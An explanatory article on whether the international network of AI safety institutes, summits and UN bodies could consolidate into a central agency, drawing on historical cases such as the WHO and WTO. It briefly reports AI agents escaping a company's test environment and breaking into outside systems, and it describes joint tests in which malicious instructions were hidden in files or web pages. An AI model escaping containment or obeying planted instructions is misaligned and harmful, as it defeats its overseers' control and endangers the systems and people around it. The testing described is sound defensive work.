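# Whether a networked international AI regime could centralize later as stakes rise

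## What a network of AI bodies is, and what centralizing it would mean

International AI governance consists of the agreements, meetings and organizations through which governments try to manage artificial intelligence together, with nobody in charge of the whole. Some of the organizations are decades old and added AI to their existing work, while others were created in the last few years, when governments began to worry about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

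On 23 November 2026, at the close of a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres described protections against AI risks as fragmented. He asked states to begin talks on a common framework for testing, transparency and independent oversight of advanced models (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), and he wanted them to develop it within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Such a framework need not involve a new agency. One might still grow out of the present arrangements if the dangers increase, but researchers disagree about how likely that is.

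### The bodies that exist now

The main ones, as of December 2026, are these:

- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network") links government testing institutes from nine countries and the European Union, and completed its first best-practice guidance in 2026, as AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes.
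- A series of AI summits, which began in Britain in 2023, brings political leaders and company heads together and yields declarations and voluntary promises.
- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in August 2025, assesses evidence for governments, as Stokel-Walker (2026) explained in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*
- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum of the same date, first met in July 2026, and 111 of the countries there had never before joined any discussion on AI, by Guterres's count.
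- The OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, maintains a set of AI Principles from 2019 and houses the Global Partnership on AI.
- The G7's Hiroshima Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023.
- UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021.
- The Council of Europe, a human rights organization, adopted a framework convention on AI in 2024, meaning a treaty that sets principles and creates institutions first and leaves detailed duties for later.
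- ISO and IEC, two federations of national standards bodies, write technical standards that companies may choose to follow.
- The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, runs an initiative named AI for Good.
- The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported.

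Many of the network's initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles, as Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) observed in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals. The network is also moving in several directions. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) identifies three: coalitions of like-minded states, the narrow US–China deal, and UN processes open to everyone. In September 2026, the White House science adviser warned the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance."

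### Network, agency and the ground between them

A networked regime is a set of separate bodies that coordinate on one problem with no common superior. The bodies listed above form one, and the Network, with a capital N, is a single member of it. Political scientists use a near-synonym, "regime complex", for overlapping institutions on one subject that do not rank above one another. Fragmentation means that several bodies with overlapping tasks and different members govern one problem. People tend to call this situation a "network" when they approve of it and "fragmentation" when they do not.

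A central agency is one permanent organization with a treaty mandate, its own staff and authority over several core tasks. It must have all of these, so a permanent office that just organizes meetings does not qualify, and neither does a treaty whose members do no more than meet once a year.

Centralization means moving tasks, money or authority from several bodies to one. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) stresses that it comes in degrees. Trade is largely governed under the World Trade Organization, while environmental treaties are far more scattered. For AI, a small step would be for testing institutes to agree on one method and accept each other's results. A larger step would be to create a shared secretariat, the permanent staff of an international body, with its own funding. A still larger step would be a treaty that let this secretariat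 test models in every member state, with or without the national institute's agreement.

A regime can be strong without being centralized. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which developers who train models using more than a set amount of computation would face audits of their models, security and management. An international network of safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Although no such treaty exists, the proposed network would have more power over companies than most international agencies have ever had.

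### A five-part scale

Five properties give a clearer comparison between bodies than the words "central" and "strong", which are too vague. A body can rate high on some of these properties and low on others.

| Property | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | A joint statement that any government can drop | A treaty in force that creates the body and sets its powers |
| Staff and budget | Officials on loan, no common fund | A permanent secretariat with regular dues from members |
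| Power to bind members | Reports and advice | Decisions that members must carry out |
| Power to inspect | Members report on themselves | The body's own inspectors enter sites |
| Breadth of membership | A few like-minded states | Nearly all states, including the leading powers in the field |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate in Vienna, is a common model in calls for an AI agency. It has a firm legal mandate under its founding treaty, the Statute, which came into force on 29 July 1957 (UN-Oceans). Under the Statute, a Director General heads the staff for a four-year term, and neither the Director General nor the staff may take instructions from any outside source. The Statute also directs the agency to keep its permanent staff to a minimum. The regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, the same as the year before, including €171.4 million for nuclear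 verification, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). The agency's 180 member states have one vote each in the General Conference, but the smaller Board of Governors does most of the governing, and the ten members most advanced in atomic technology are guaranteed seats on it.

The IAEA has less power to bind states than its reputation might suggest. Its safety standards apply only to its own operations, to projects that use its materials or help, and where states ask for them. Its safeguards, the checks that nuclear material is not going into weapons, cover only what the agency supplies and what states have agreed to put under them.

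Once safeguards apply, inspectors have broad rights. They "shall have access at all times to all places and data" needed to account for the material, according to the English text printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974). The agency had safeguards in place for 190 states in 2024, according to DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024*. That is more states than it has members, because the duty to accept safeguards comes largely from a separate treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But inspectors do not always get the access they have a right to. The agency stopped all in-field verification in Iran in February 2026, as the Director General of the IAEA (2026) told its Board in June. Any placement on the scale therefore has to separate the power a treaty grants from the access inspectors actually get.

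The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, also rests on a treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, and nearly every state belongs to it. Its inspection powers are around the middle of the range. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a paper by researchers at AI companies and universities, describe how ICAO monitors whether countries have adopted the recommended regulations, and how organizations of this type in some cases check that countries enforce them. These checks apply to national regulators. ICAO binds countries indirectly. A country may notify ICAO that its own rules differ from the standard, but other member states bar flights from countries that ICAO has not certified from entering their airspace.

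The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is an assessment body that reports the state of scientific knowledge to governments. It makes no rules and aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Two UN organizations founded it in 1988 without a treaty of its own. According to Ho and colleagues, 234 scientists from 66 states wrote one recent assessment, which drew on 14,000 papers. Government representatives and scientists review key documents line by line, and any change must be consistent with the underlying scientific report. The IPCC scores low on mandate, binding power and inspection, and high only on membership. Within its single task, though, it is highly centralized, because governments have no rival panel of comparable standing on climate science.

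### The tasks, and why they can centralize separately

The IPCC's case suggests asking about centralization one task at a time. The usual starting point is Ho and colleagues' list of eight functions that AI governance might require internationally. They noted which ones somebody was already performing in 2023 and grouped all eight under four possible institutions.

| Function | International efforts in 2023 | Possible institution |
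|---|---|---|
| Conduct or support AI safety research | None listed | AI Safety Project |
| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | OECD, Global Partnership on AI, G7, ITU | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Develop frontier AI | None listed | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Distribute AI and enable access to it | None listed | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Set safety norms and standards | ISO/IEC | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
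| Support implementation of standards | None listed | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Monitor compliance | None listed | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Control inputs such as chips | Semiconductor export controls | Advanced AI Governance Organization |

Each institution has precedents outside AI. The Commission resembles the IPCC. The Governance Organization draws on ICAO, the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. Precedents for the Collaborative include Gavi, a public-private partnership that supplies vaccines to poorer countries. The precedents for the Safety Project are large joint laboratories such as CERN.

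Not every goal requires every function. On the same map, harmonizing national regulation requires only standards and help applying them. Managing the risks of rivalry between states requires compliance monitoring and control of inputs, the two functions closest to arms control. "An AI agency" can therefore mean a body that smooths trade or one that restrains a race between states, and the first is far easier to build.

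The evidence on AI fits better under a slightly different list of six tasks:

1. Assessing the science, which is the Commission's job on the map above.
2. Setting standards.
3. Testing models, which falls partly under safety research and partly under monitoring, since an audit may include a test.
4. Collecting reports of incidents, such as a model that escapes its test environment.
5. Verification: checking, by inspection or technical means, that a state or company keeps a commitment.
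6. Enforcement, meaning some cost for those who break the rules.

The eight functions of 2023 do not include incident reporting, but it has since become an active topic. The US–China channel is about incidents, and Xinhua reported that Guterres, speaking in Barbados, asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

The tasks demand different things of governments. An assessment panel benefits from broad membership, although Ho and colleagues warn that wide political representation may make it harder to reach scientific consensus on such an unsettled subject. Standard-setting involves a trade-off between broad membership and speed. International standards usually take a long time to develop, and the same paper suggests that small groups of frontier AI states may have to deal with urgent risks at first, with wider membership where lasting agreement matters more. Smaller groups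 decide faster but may find it harder to enlist other countries later.

Verification is the most demanding task. Ho and colleagues describe methods that range from self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, to inspections of large data centers, partly modeled on the IAEA's. ICAO's checks on national regulators fall in between. The more intrusive the method, the harder it is to get states to agree. They fear that others will cheat secretly, but also that inspectors will pass their secrets to an adversary. Enforcement may not need a central body. Governments could refuse AI imports from uncertified countries, much as they close their airspace, or make access to advanced AI and computing power depend on joining the regime.

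So one task could be centralized without the others. A plausible outcome is a single widely recognized scientific panel, a dozen testing institutes that share their findings, and no body that verifies anything. Some tasks do fit together naturally. Ho and colleagues think a Commission could also do its own research, or a Safety Project could gradually take on consensus-building. They do not claim that their grouping is the best, and they leave open whether new or existing organizations should do the work. Much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics about an agency is over whether success at an easy task would lead to progress on the harder ones.

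### The question

The question is whether the networked regime of late 2026 could turn into a central agency if governments come to believe that far more is at stake in AI than they believe now. Higher stakes may mean more capable models, sharper military rivalry or an accident with many victims. More frequent meetings would not count as centralization. A treaty that gave one body the job of testing models, and the staff to do it, would centralize testing, but a central agency would need authority over several core tasks.

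Time matters too. An agency that arrived after the decisive systems were already in use would answer the question in form only.

Whether the regime could centralize politically is a separate question from whether the result would be any good. Cihon and colleagues, for instance, warn that an inadequate central body may be worse than fragmentation. But views on the second question affect the first, because governments that think an agency is a bad idea will not build one. The American warning about "global governance" is therefore both an opinion about what is desirable and a fact about what is possible.

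There are four main views. Some expect the Network and the summits to grow gradually into an agency, taking on staff, duties and members as governments find the work useful. Others hope that a crisis would shake governments into adopting a treaty drafted beforehand. Pessimists expect lock-in, where an early arrangement becomes too costly or too well defended to replace, so they think fragmentation will be permanent. A fourth group thinks it would be enough to keep the network and centralize a few tasks within it.

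## How loose international regimes became central organizations in the past

Those who expect the Network and the summits to grow into an agency can point to precedents. Telecommunications, public health and world trade each have a central organization today, and in each field governments first spent decades working through looser arrangements.

The table covers seven consolidations. The gap is the number of completed years from the signing of the earliest agreement to the day the new body or treaty took effect. The sponsor is whoever proposed the plan and pressed for it.

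| From and to | Start | Central body or treaty | Gap | Trigger | Sponsor | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph and radio unions to the ITU | 17 May 1865 (telegraph); 1906 (radio) | Merger treaty 10 December 1932; new union 1 January 1934 | 68 (27 from the radio treaty) | Telephone and radio had outgrown a telegraph treaty | No single state stands out | Office in Berne, technical committees, regulations |
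| Prewar health offices to the World Health Organization (WHO) | 9 December 1907 | 7 April 1948 | 40 | Second World War and the founding of the UN | UN Economic and Social Council | Treaty duties, disease reporting, field programs |
| General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) to the World Trade Organization (WTO) | 30 October 1947 | 1 January 1995 | 47 | Conflicting side agreements; new subjects such as services | European Community and Canada | Staff, working practices, members |
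| Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC) to the OECD | 16 April 1948 | 30 September 1961 | 13 | Europe's recovery | United States and its European partners | Legal identity, voting rule, European members |
| Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) to the OSCE, where "Organization" replaced "Conference" | 1 August 1975 | 1 January 1995 | 19 | End of the Cold War | The participating governments jointly | Commitments, consensus rule, members, small offices |
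| Opium conventions to the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs | 23 January 1912 | Signature 30 March 1961; in force 13 December 1964 | 52 | Overlapping drug treaties | UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs | Existing controls, work of two supervisory boards |
| European Coal and Steel Community to the European Union | 18 April 1951 | 1 November 1993 | 42 | Single market, currency plans, German reunification | France and Germany | Members, laws, court, executive |

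The median gap is 42 years, but the figures depend on some debatable choices. International quarantine conferences began in 1851, so the WHO's gap could just as well be nearly a century. The European gap would be 16 years if the decisive step were the 1967 merger of the three communities' executives.

The seven are also less alike than a single table suggests. The OEEC and the Coal and Steel Community were already single organizations with treaties and staff, so they had no network to consolidate. The OSCE still lacks a founding treaty, and the Single Convention mainly merged rules. That leaves the ITU, the WHO and the WTO as the cases in which something like a network became something like a central agency. (The IAEA is absent because governments founded it from scratch.)

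### Gradual growth: telecommunications and trade

Twenty states founded the International Telegraph Union in 1865, and three years later they gave it an office in Berne with three staff, according to ITU's overview of its history. Radio began as a separate regime. In 1902 an American shore station refused a courtesy message from Prince Henry of Prussia because his ship carried equipment of a different type and nationality. Germany called a conference the next year, and a radio treaty followed in 1906. The radio states asked the Berne office to do the work rather than opening their own, and its radio section opened on 1 May 1907.

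Technical committees for telephone, telegraph and radio standards were added in the 1920s. ITU's *International Telegraph Conference (Madrid, 1932)* recounts that the telegraph and radio conferences met in Madrid at the same time in 1932 and decided to merge. They combined the telegraph convention of 1875 with the radio convention of 1927, which were later versions of the 1865 and 1906 texts. One office had already served both regimes for 25 years, so the merger gave legal form to a working arrangement.

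In trade, twenty-three countries signed GATT as a stopgap until a planned trade organization could be set up. That organization was never created, and GATT stayed provisional for 47 years (the WTO's *The GATT years*). Patterson and Patterson (1994), in *The Road from GATT to MTO*, describe how its members added committees, practices and rules as problems came up, until GATT had many features of an organization. Gardner Patterson had been GATT's deputy director-general. A modest attempt to create a formal organization in 1955 failed because the United States opposed it and the other members apparently did not feel strongly about it.

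The regime then became more fragmented. Membership more than doubled in the 1960s. In the 1970s, governments wanted rules on trade barriers other than tariffs but found GATT almost impossible to amend, so they wrote side agreements. Only some members signed each one, and each had its own, often different, rules for settling disputes.

The European Community cited this fragmentation in 1990 when it proposed a new organization, drawing heavily on a study by the legal scholar John Jackson. Canada made a similar proposal, partly to reduce the pressure for regional deals and unilateral action. But when ministers met in Brussels that December, the annex headed "Basic Elements of an Organizational Agreement" was blank. GATT's director-general, Arthur Dunkel, presented a full draft a year later.

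Under the draft, the old GATT would lapse, and a country that wanted to stay in the system had to accept all the agreements together, except four of the older side agreements. This ended picking and choosing because a country that stayed out could lose the market access it already had. Robert Hudec, a trade law professor quoted by Patterson and Patterson, observed that developing countries would be making new concessions in return for keeping that access.

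The United States was the only negotiating country to strongly oppose the draft organization, partly because a simple majority of votes could settle what the agreements meant. The final treaty of April 1994, the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, created an organization with less power over its members than Dunkel's draft had proposed. It requires three quarters of the members to settle an interpretation, and it keeps GATT's habit of deciding by consensus. Most amendments that change members' rights and duties bind only those who accept them, whereas under the draft, acceptance by two thirds would have bound everyone.

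The treaty also turned GATT's secretariat into the WTO's as far as practicable, kept its head in office for the time being, and retained GATT's past decisions and customary practices as a guide for the new body.

Cihon and colleagues treat the WTO as a case of coordination from below that slowly became centralization, after decades of inaction and forum shopping, in which states pick whichever body suits them. This fits the GATT years but understates the last step. In the 1980s, the side agreements were not moving toward a common organization on their own. Governments had to draft one, bargain over it and make membership a condition of keeping older benefits. They also had to do this with far more participants than before. Cihon and colleagues note that tariff negotiations took 8 months in 1947 and 91 months in the round that began in 1986, which had 125 parties.

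### Postwar reconstruction: health

The WHO is the clearest case of separate bodies merging. Before the Second World War, an office in Paris circulated information on disease and administered quarantine treaties, the League of Nations ran its own health organization, and the Americas had a regional bureau. The Paris and League bodies worked alongside each other between the wars but did not merge.

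After the war, the change to a central health organization took less than two years. *The World Health Organization*, a United Nations yearbook chapter from the period, reports that a New York conference of 64 states adopted the WHO's constitution on 22 July 1946. The conference also set up an interim commission of 18 states, which started work without waiting for ratification. The commission took over the League's disease reporting that October and the epidemiological work of UNRRA, the Allied relief agency, in December. By the following April it also had UNRRA's health programs in Europe and the Far East. The WHO came into being on 7 April 1948, once 26 UN members had accepted the constitution.

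Closing the Paris office took a separate treaty. Under the *Protocol concerning the Office International d'Hygiene Publique*, also of July 1946, each signatory agreed to end the 1907 agreement that had created the office. If any party to that agreement had not consented by 15 November 1949, the signatories would withdraw from it. The protocol also passed on the office's duties under 15 other agreements, including the drug conventions of 1925 and 1931. The American bureau was instead to become the WHO's regional organization when 14 of its 21 member states had ratified the new constitution, a condition they met in early 1949.

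The merger went quickly in large part because the League was being wound up, relief work needed a new home, and governments were setting up many UN agencies. Merging still took considerable work, and the interim commission did much of it before the permanent organization existed.

### Change of purpose: the OECD, the OSCE and two mixed cases

Governments created the OEEC to administer American and Canadian aid under the Marshall Plan. Once Europe had recovered, the OEEC's members turned it into the OECD, a forum for economic policy, and brought in the United States and Canada as full members. Under the *Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (HMSO, 1962), the organization kept its legal personality, but its earlier decisions and recommendations lapsed unless the new council approved them. The 13-year gap is the shortest in the table, probably because there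 were no rival offices to merge.

The OSCE is a useful warning for anyone who hopes that a series of summits will become an agency. It began with a summit in Helsinki in 1975 and continued as conferences between East and West. When the Cold War ended, the participating states set up a small secretariat, a conflict prevention center and an election office. Over the next four years, they added regular meetings and field missions, and renamed it an organization.

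The new name had no formal legal effect. According to the UK government's *What is the OSCE?* (2015), the OSCE still had no legal personality under international law two decades later, and its commitments were political, not legally binding. Western governments had kept its bureaucracy small to save money and to retain influence over it. Russia at one point wanted to place the OSCE above the other European security bodies, which would have given Russia a veto over NATO's expansion, and Western states resisted. Later Russia grew dissatisfied and held up the 2005 budget for five months. The OSCE had gained staff and tasks during a few years of unusually friendly relations, and it had little protection when those relations worsened.

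The remaining two cases don't fit any of these patterns neatly. The Coal and Steel Community had binding powers from the start, but only over two industries, and its members extended this approach to other fields over four decades. The Single Convention replaced most of the drug treaties written since 1912 and replaced two supervisory boards with the International Narcotics Control Board, which started work in 1968.

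### What AI governance has and lacks

Like trade around 1980, AI governance today has many instruments with different members and different rules. The testing institutes in the Network are working out common methods, which is the kind of technical cooperation that preceded the ITU merger. The UN could host a new body and already has a panel and a dialogue to build on. Its Secretary-General, Guterres, is asking for a common framework.

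Several things that mattered in the successful cases are missing:

- **A common office.** The telegraph and radio treaties shared a staff long before they merged, and GATT's secretariat served many of the trade agreements. No single office serves the Network, the summits, the OECD and the UN panel.
- **Something to lose.** Countries accepted the WTO package partly because refusing it would have cost them market access. A government that ignores an AI declaration loses almost nothing. No agreement yet makes access to advanced models or chips depend on membership.
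- **Vacant ground.** The war left health work without a settled home. The AI bodies are all active, and each has members who value it.
- **A great-power sponsor**, meaning a leading state that pays for, joins and defends an organization. American opposition did not stop the WTO, but the United States supported the stated aims of that draft and objected to how it went about them. Its warning in 2026 against any drift toward global governance of AI is an objection to the aim itself.

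The AI summits are closest in legal form to the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) before 1990, a series of meetings that produced political commitments and had no permanent staff. That comparison suggests the summits could gain a secretariat if relations between the great powers improve, but it gives much less reason to expect a treaty.

### The selection problem

All seven cases in the table were included because they consolidated, so they cannot be used to estimate how often loose regimes become central organizations. To estimate that, a researcher would have to take every loose regime that existed at some date, such as 1950, and track what happened to each one.

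Environmental governance is an obvious contrast to the seven cases. Cihon and colleagues describe hundreds of environmental agreements, none of which has to defer to the UN's environment program when they overlap. One result has been contradictory policies. From 1987 the ozone treaty encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which do not harm the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly three decades to resolve the conflict. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Negotiators later weakened the Paris Agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

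Cybersecurity governance is even more scattered, with separate bodies dealing with technical standards, crime, human rights and warfare. The UN's Internet Governance Forum discusses all of these, but has no mandate to consolidate principles, let alone negotiate a treaty. The states with the strongest cyber capabilities have broadly opposed a convention on cyberwarfare.

Overlap and contradiction are not enough to produce a central organization, since environmental governance has both now, as trade did before the WTO, and has not centralized. A permanent secretariat is not enough either, since the UN climate convention has one and many climate initiatives still operate outside the convention.

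The comparison cannot establish why some regimes consolidate and others stay fragmented. The two fragmented regimes were chosen by hand, so they are as selective a sample as the seven consolidated ones, and trade, climate and cybersecurity differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. Some of the apparent failures may also just be young. The climate convention dates from 1992, so it is 34 years old, and five of the seven cases in the table took longer than that to consolidate. GATT reached the same age in 1981, two years after its members had finished writing the side agreements, and an observer at that point could reasonably have concluded that the trade regime was fragmenting permanently.

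Comparing the same regime at different times gives better evidence, because more of the background stays the same. GATT's members failed to create an organization in 1955 and succeeded in 1994, although the United States opposed the proposal under discussion both times. The other members' attitude had changed. They let the matter drop in 1955, but by the early 1990s the European Community and Canada considered an organization critical to the whole trade round and were willing to renegotiate the text until the United States could accept it. For AI, the middle powers' position may therefore be as informative as that of the United States, especially whether they would give up anything of value to get a central body.

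## The case that the safety-institute network and summits can grow into an agency

In September 2026, the leaders of twenty countries, including some middle powers, and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to consider creating an international institution for frontier AI. Seven weeks later, a partly different group of governments met in Paris and signed a declaration with several AI companies, in which they promised common methods for testing models. Neither text creates an organization, but both propose building on existing arrangements.

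The argument for gradual growth begins with testing. A government that wants to know whether a model can help someone write malware has to test it, and two countries can compare their results only if they test in the same way, so their institutes agree on methods. Companies would rather pass one test than ten, so they press for the agreed method. Regulators cite it because writing their own would take more work, and it becomes a standard in practice, whatever its legal status.

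Somebody has to revise standards as models change, keep secret test questions out of training data, check that testers are competent and settle disputes over results. Officials on loan can do this for a while, but the work grows with the number of models and members, and eventually a permanent office becomes cheaper. Its staff will soon know more about testing frontier models than most governments do. When governments later want a commitment verified, perhaps in a hurry, they give the job to the people who can already do it and write a treaty that formalizes their role.

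The argument is appealing largely because each step is useful in itself and no government has to accept an agency at the outset. It also has precedents in the shared telegraph and radio office and in GATT's slow growth into the WTO. It can be checked against events, because governments have been working on common testing methods since 2024.

### How the Network works

The Network builds on a statement of intent on AI safety science that governments released at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, according to Australia's Department of Industry. It held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and each takes part through an AI safety institute or a similar government office.

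The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) coordinates the Network in 2026 and leads the drafting of its guidance, according to the institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members tend to meet alongside other events, such as the machine-learning conferences in Vancouver and San Diego in 2025 and in Seoul in July 2026.

The institutes' main joint work has been three testing exercises. In the first, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download, on public sets of questions. They knew some of the questions were too easy for it, but the purpose was to compare the testers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes what they learned.

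On grade-school math problems, Singapore at first scored the model at 89.9% and the United States at 96.4%. The teams shared their code and found that their software extracted answers from the model's output differently and that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On a reading test, the British score was 73.3 and the American score was 82.7, because the Americans had chosen to let the model reason step by step and had put more work into its instructions. Debugging can't resolve that kind of difference, so the institutes would need a rule for how hard testers should try to get the best out of a model.

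The second exercise, in February 2025, covered languages and cybersecurity. The third, which the Network published that July, covered AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes both parts in detail.

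For the fraud and leakage part, the institutes assembled 156 tasks in English, mostly from public sets, and translated them into eight other languages. Some tasks openly asked the agent to do harm, and it passed by refusing. Others were harmless requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, which the agent had to ignore without refusing the whole task. The larger of two models passed about 46% of the time on average and the smaller about 23%. The best results in the second exercise, which used conversations, had reached about 99%, but the models and topics were different, and each figure comes from a single run.

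The results on grading matter more for the argument about standards. Two other models graded the agents' behavior, and human annotators then graded it themselves. The humans disagreed with one AI judge in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and with the other in 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient. The annotators also disagreed with each other, for instance over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on such cases before testing starts. That amounts to setting standards, which supports the claim that joint testing creates a need for common rules.

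The exercises give less support to the idea that members will want a common office. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, used the published record of all three exercises to code what each institute had done. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analyzing the results. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some tests of their own. Kenya did translation and annotation and wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record that it or Canada ran a model in any exercise. The United States did not take part in the third exercise.

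The members that would gain most from a shared office with its own computers have the least to contribute to it, while Britain and Singapore already have most of what it would provide. Kenya is an example. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and although Kenyan staff annotated the Kiswahili results, the lead institute owned the scoring tools.

Joint testing also appears to have slowed. In November 2026, Adan and colleagues reported that they had found no published exercise after the third. Some work continues between pairs of members. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports a test with South Korea alone.

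The Network has since put more effort into written guidance. Its first best-practice document, completed in July 2026, is for outside evaluators of AI models. According to AISI, it covers how to define a test's purpose, choose suitable questions, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full ability, keep logs, and find errors. It builds on guidance from NIST, the American standards institute.

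Individual institutes have published essays on harder questions under their own names. Canada's institute argues for openness about methods, except for details that would help someone misuse a model or would contaminate later tests. France's discusses what to test first when time and money are short.

Twenty months from a first trial to agreed guidance is fast for international standards, even if the guidance covers mostly basics. The next subject is agents, where guidance is needed because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that systematic tests of their reliability were still limited and not standardized.

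### From Bletchley to Geneva

The summits matter to the argument because a technical network can't give itself a political mandate. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), a Turkish-language report, describes what the first two summits produced, and the table adds the later ones.

| Summit | Date | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | November 2023 | A declaration, joined by both the United States and China, that managing the risks of advanced models requires international cooperation |
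| Seoul | May 2024 | Voluntary promises by companies to assess risks and set thresholds for unacceptable danger; the statement of intent behind the Network |
| Paris | February 2025 | A closing statement that the United States and Britain declined to sign |
| Delhi | February 2026 | A slot for the Network to agree its next testing priorities; a handover to Switzerland |
| Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 | Still to come |

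The summit series has lasted, but it has not become more like an organization. The gaps between summits have grown from six months to nine, then twelve, then sixteen. The subject has also widened. Bletchley was a "safety" summit, Paris an "action" summit and Delhi an "impact" summit, and Geneva's motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

Each host also starts again with its own staff and money. According to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026), Switzerland expects to spend about six million francs and has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out its aims. The conferences that became the OSCE also had no permanent staff at this stage.

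One feature of the Geneva summit favors the gradual view. Switzerland will host it with the ITU and other UN partners, according to ANI's *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026). The ITU has a permanent staff and nearly universal membership. Co-hosting gives it no authority over what governments decide at the summit, but it could keep the records and follow up on promises between summits, which nobody does now.

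### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister and Finland's president launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly. That summer, AI agents had escaped a company's test environment and broken into outside systems. The Call makes three requests, each to a different audience.

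Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by experts who have enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organizations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

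The signatories promised less than the wording first suggests. They agreed to explore creating an institution, which commits them only to studying the idea. An institution that enables verification might only supply methods or accredit inspectors, and leave the inspecting to states. If a model crossed a threshold, the institution would call a meeting. The signatories did not settle who would set the thresholds or what the meeting could decide, and did not mention enforcement. Even the "mandatory" tests appear in a request to companies, whose protocols bind nobody else unless a government passes a law.

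Some press reports made the institution sound stronger. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a possible new body to "supervise" frontier models, though it also reported the three requests accurately. Digi.no (2026) ran the headline *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* ("Norway takes initiative for international AI control"). The Call's title probably encouraged this, but in the text "control" mainly means that humans should stay in control of AI.

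Even so, the Call matters to the gradual view because heads of government named both standards and verification as work for a single institution, and asked UN members to build on what exists. With a treaty and its own staff, such a body would come close to being a central agency.

The list of signatories is less encouraging. At the launch there were 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the official count in the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The 22 evidently included the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Germany, Spain, South Africa, Türkiye, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates were on the list. By 25 September the list had grown to 26 countries, including France, but the United States, China, Britain, Italy and Poland were still missing, Perspektif reported.

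Five of the Network's ten members were among the first signatories: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and, through von der Leyen, the EU. Britain, which coordinates the Network, was not among them. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency, so the country best placed to lead the Network toward a larger role was promoting a different forum.

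### The Paris Declaration

The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026, also called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, came from a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted, separate from the 2025 Paris summit. The full text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

The signatories commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and they recognize that the Network can help make methods and results easier to compare. They also agree to publish their evaluation findings, except sensitive ones, in a standard format and to create a shared public repository.

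Developers promise to build in the ability to shut down models under their control, including during training. They also promise to support independent evaluation, but only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Signatories commit to follow safety standards set or recognized by national authorities, under those authorities' oversight. The result is a better-coordinated network in which national governments keep the power.

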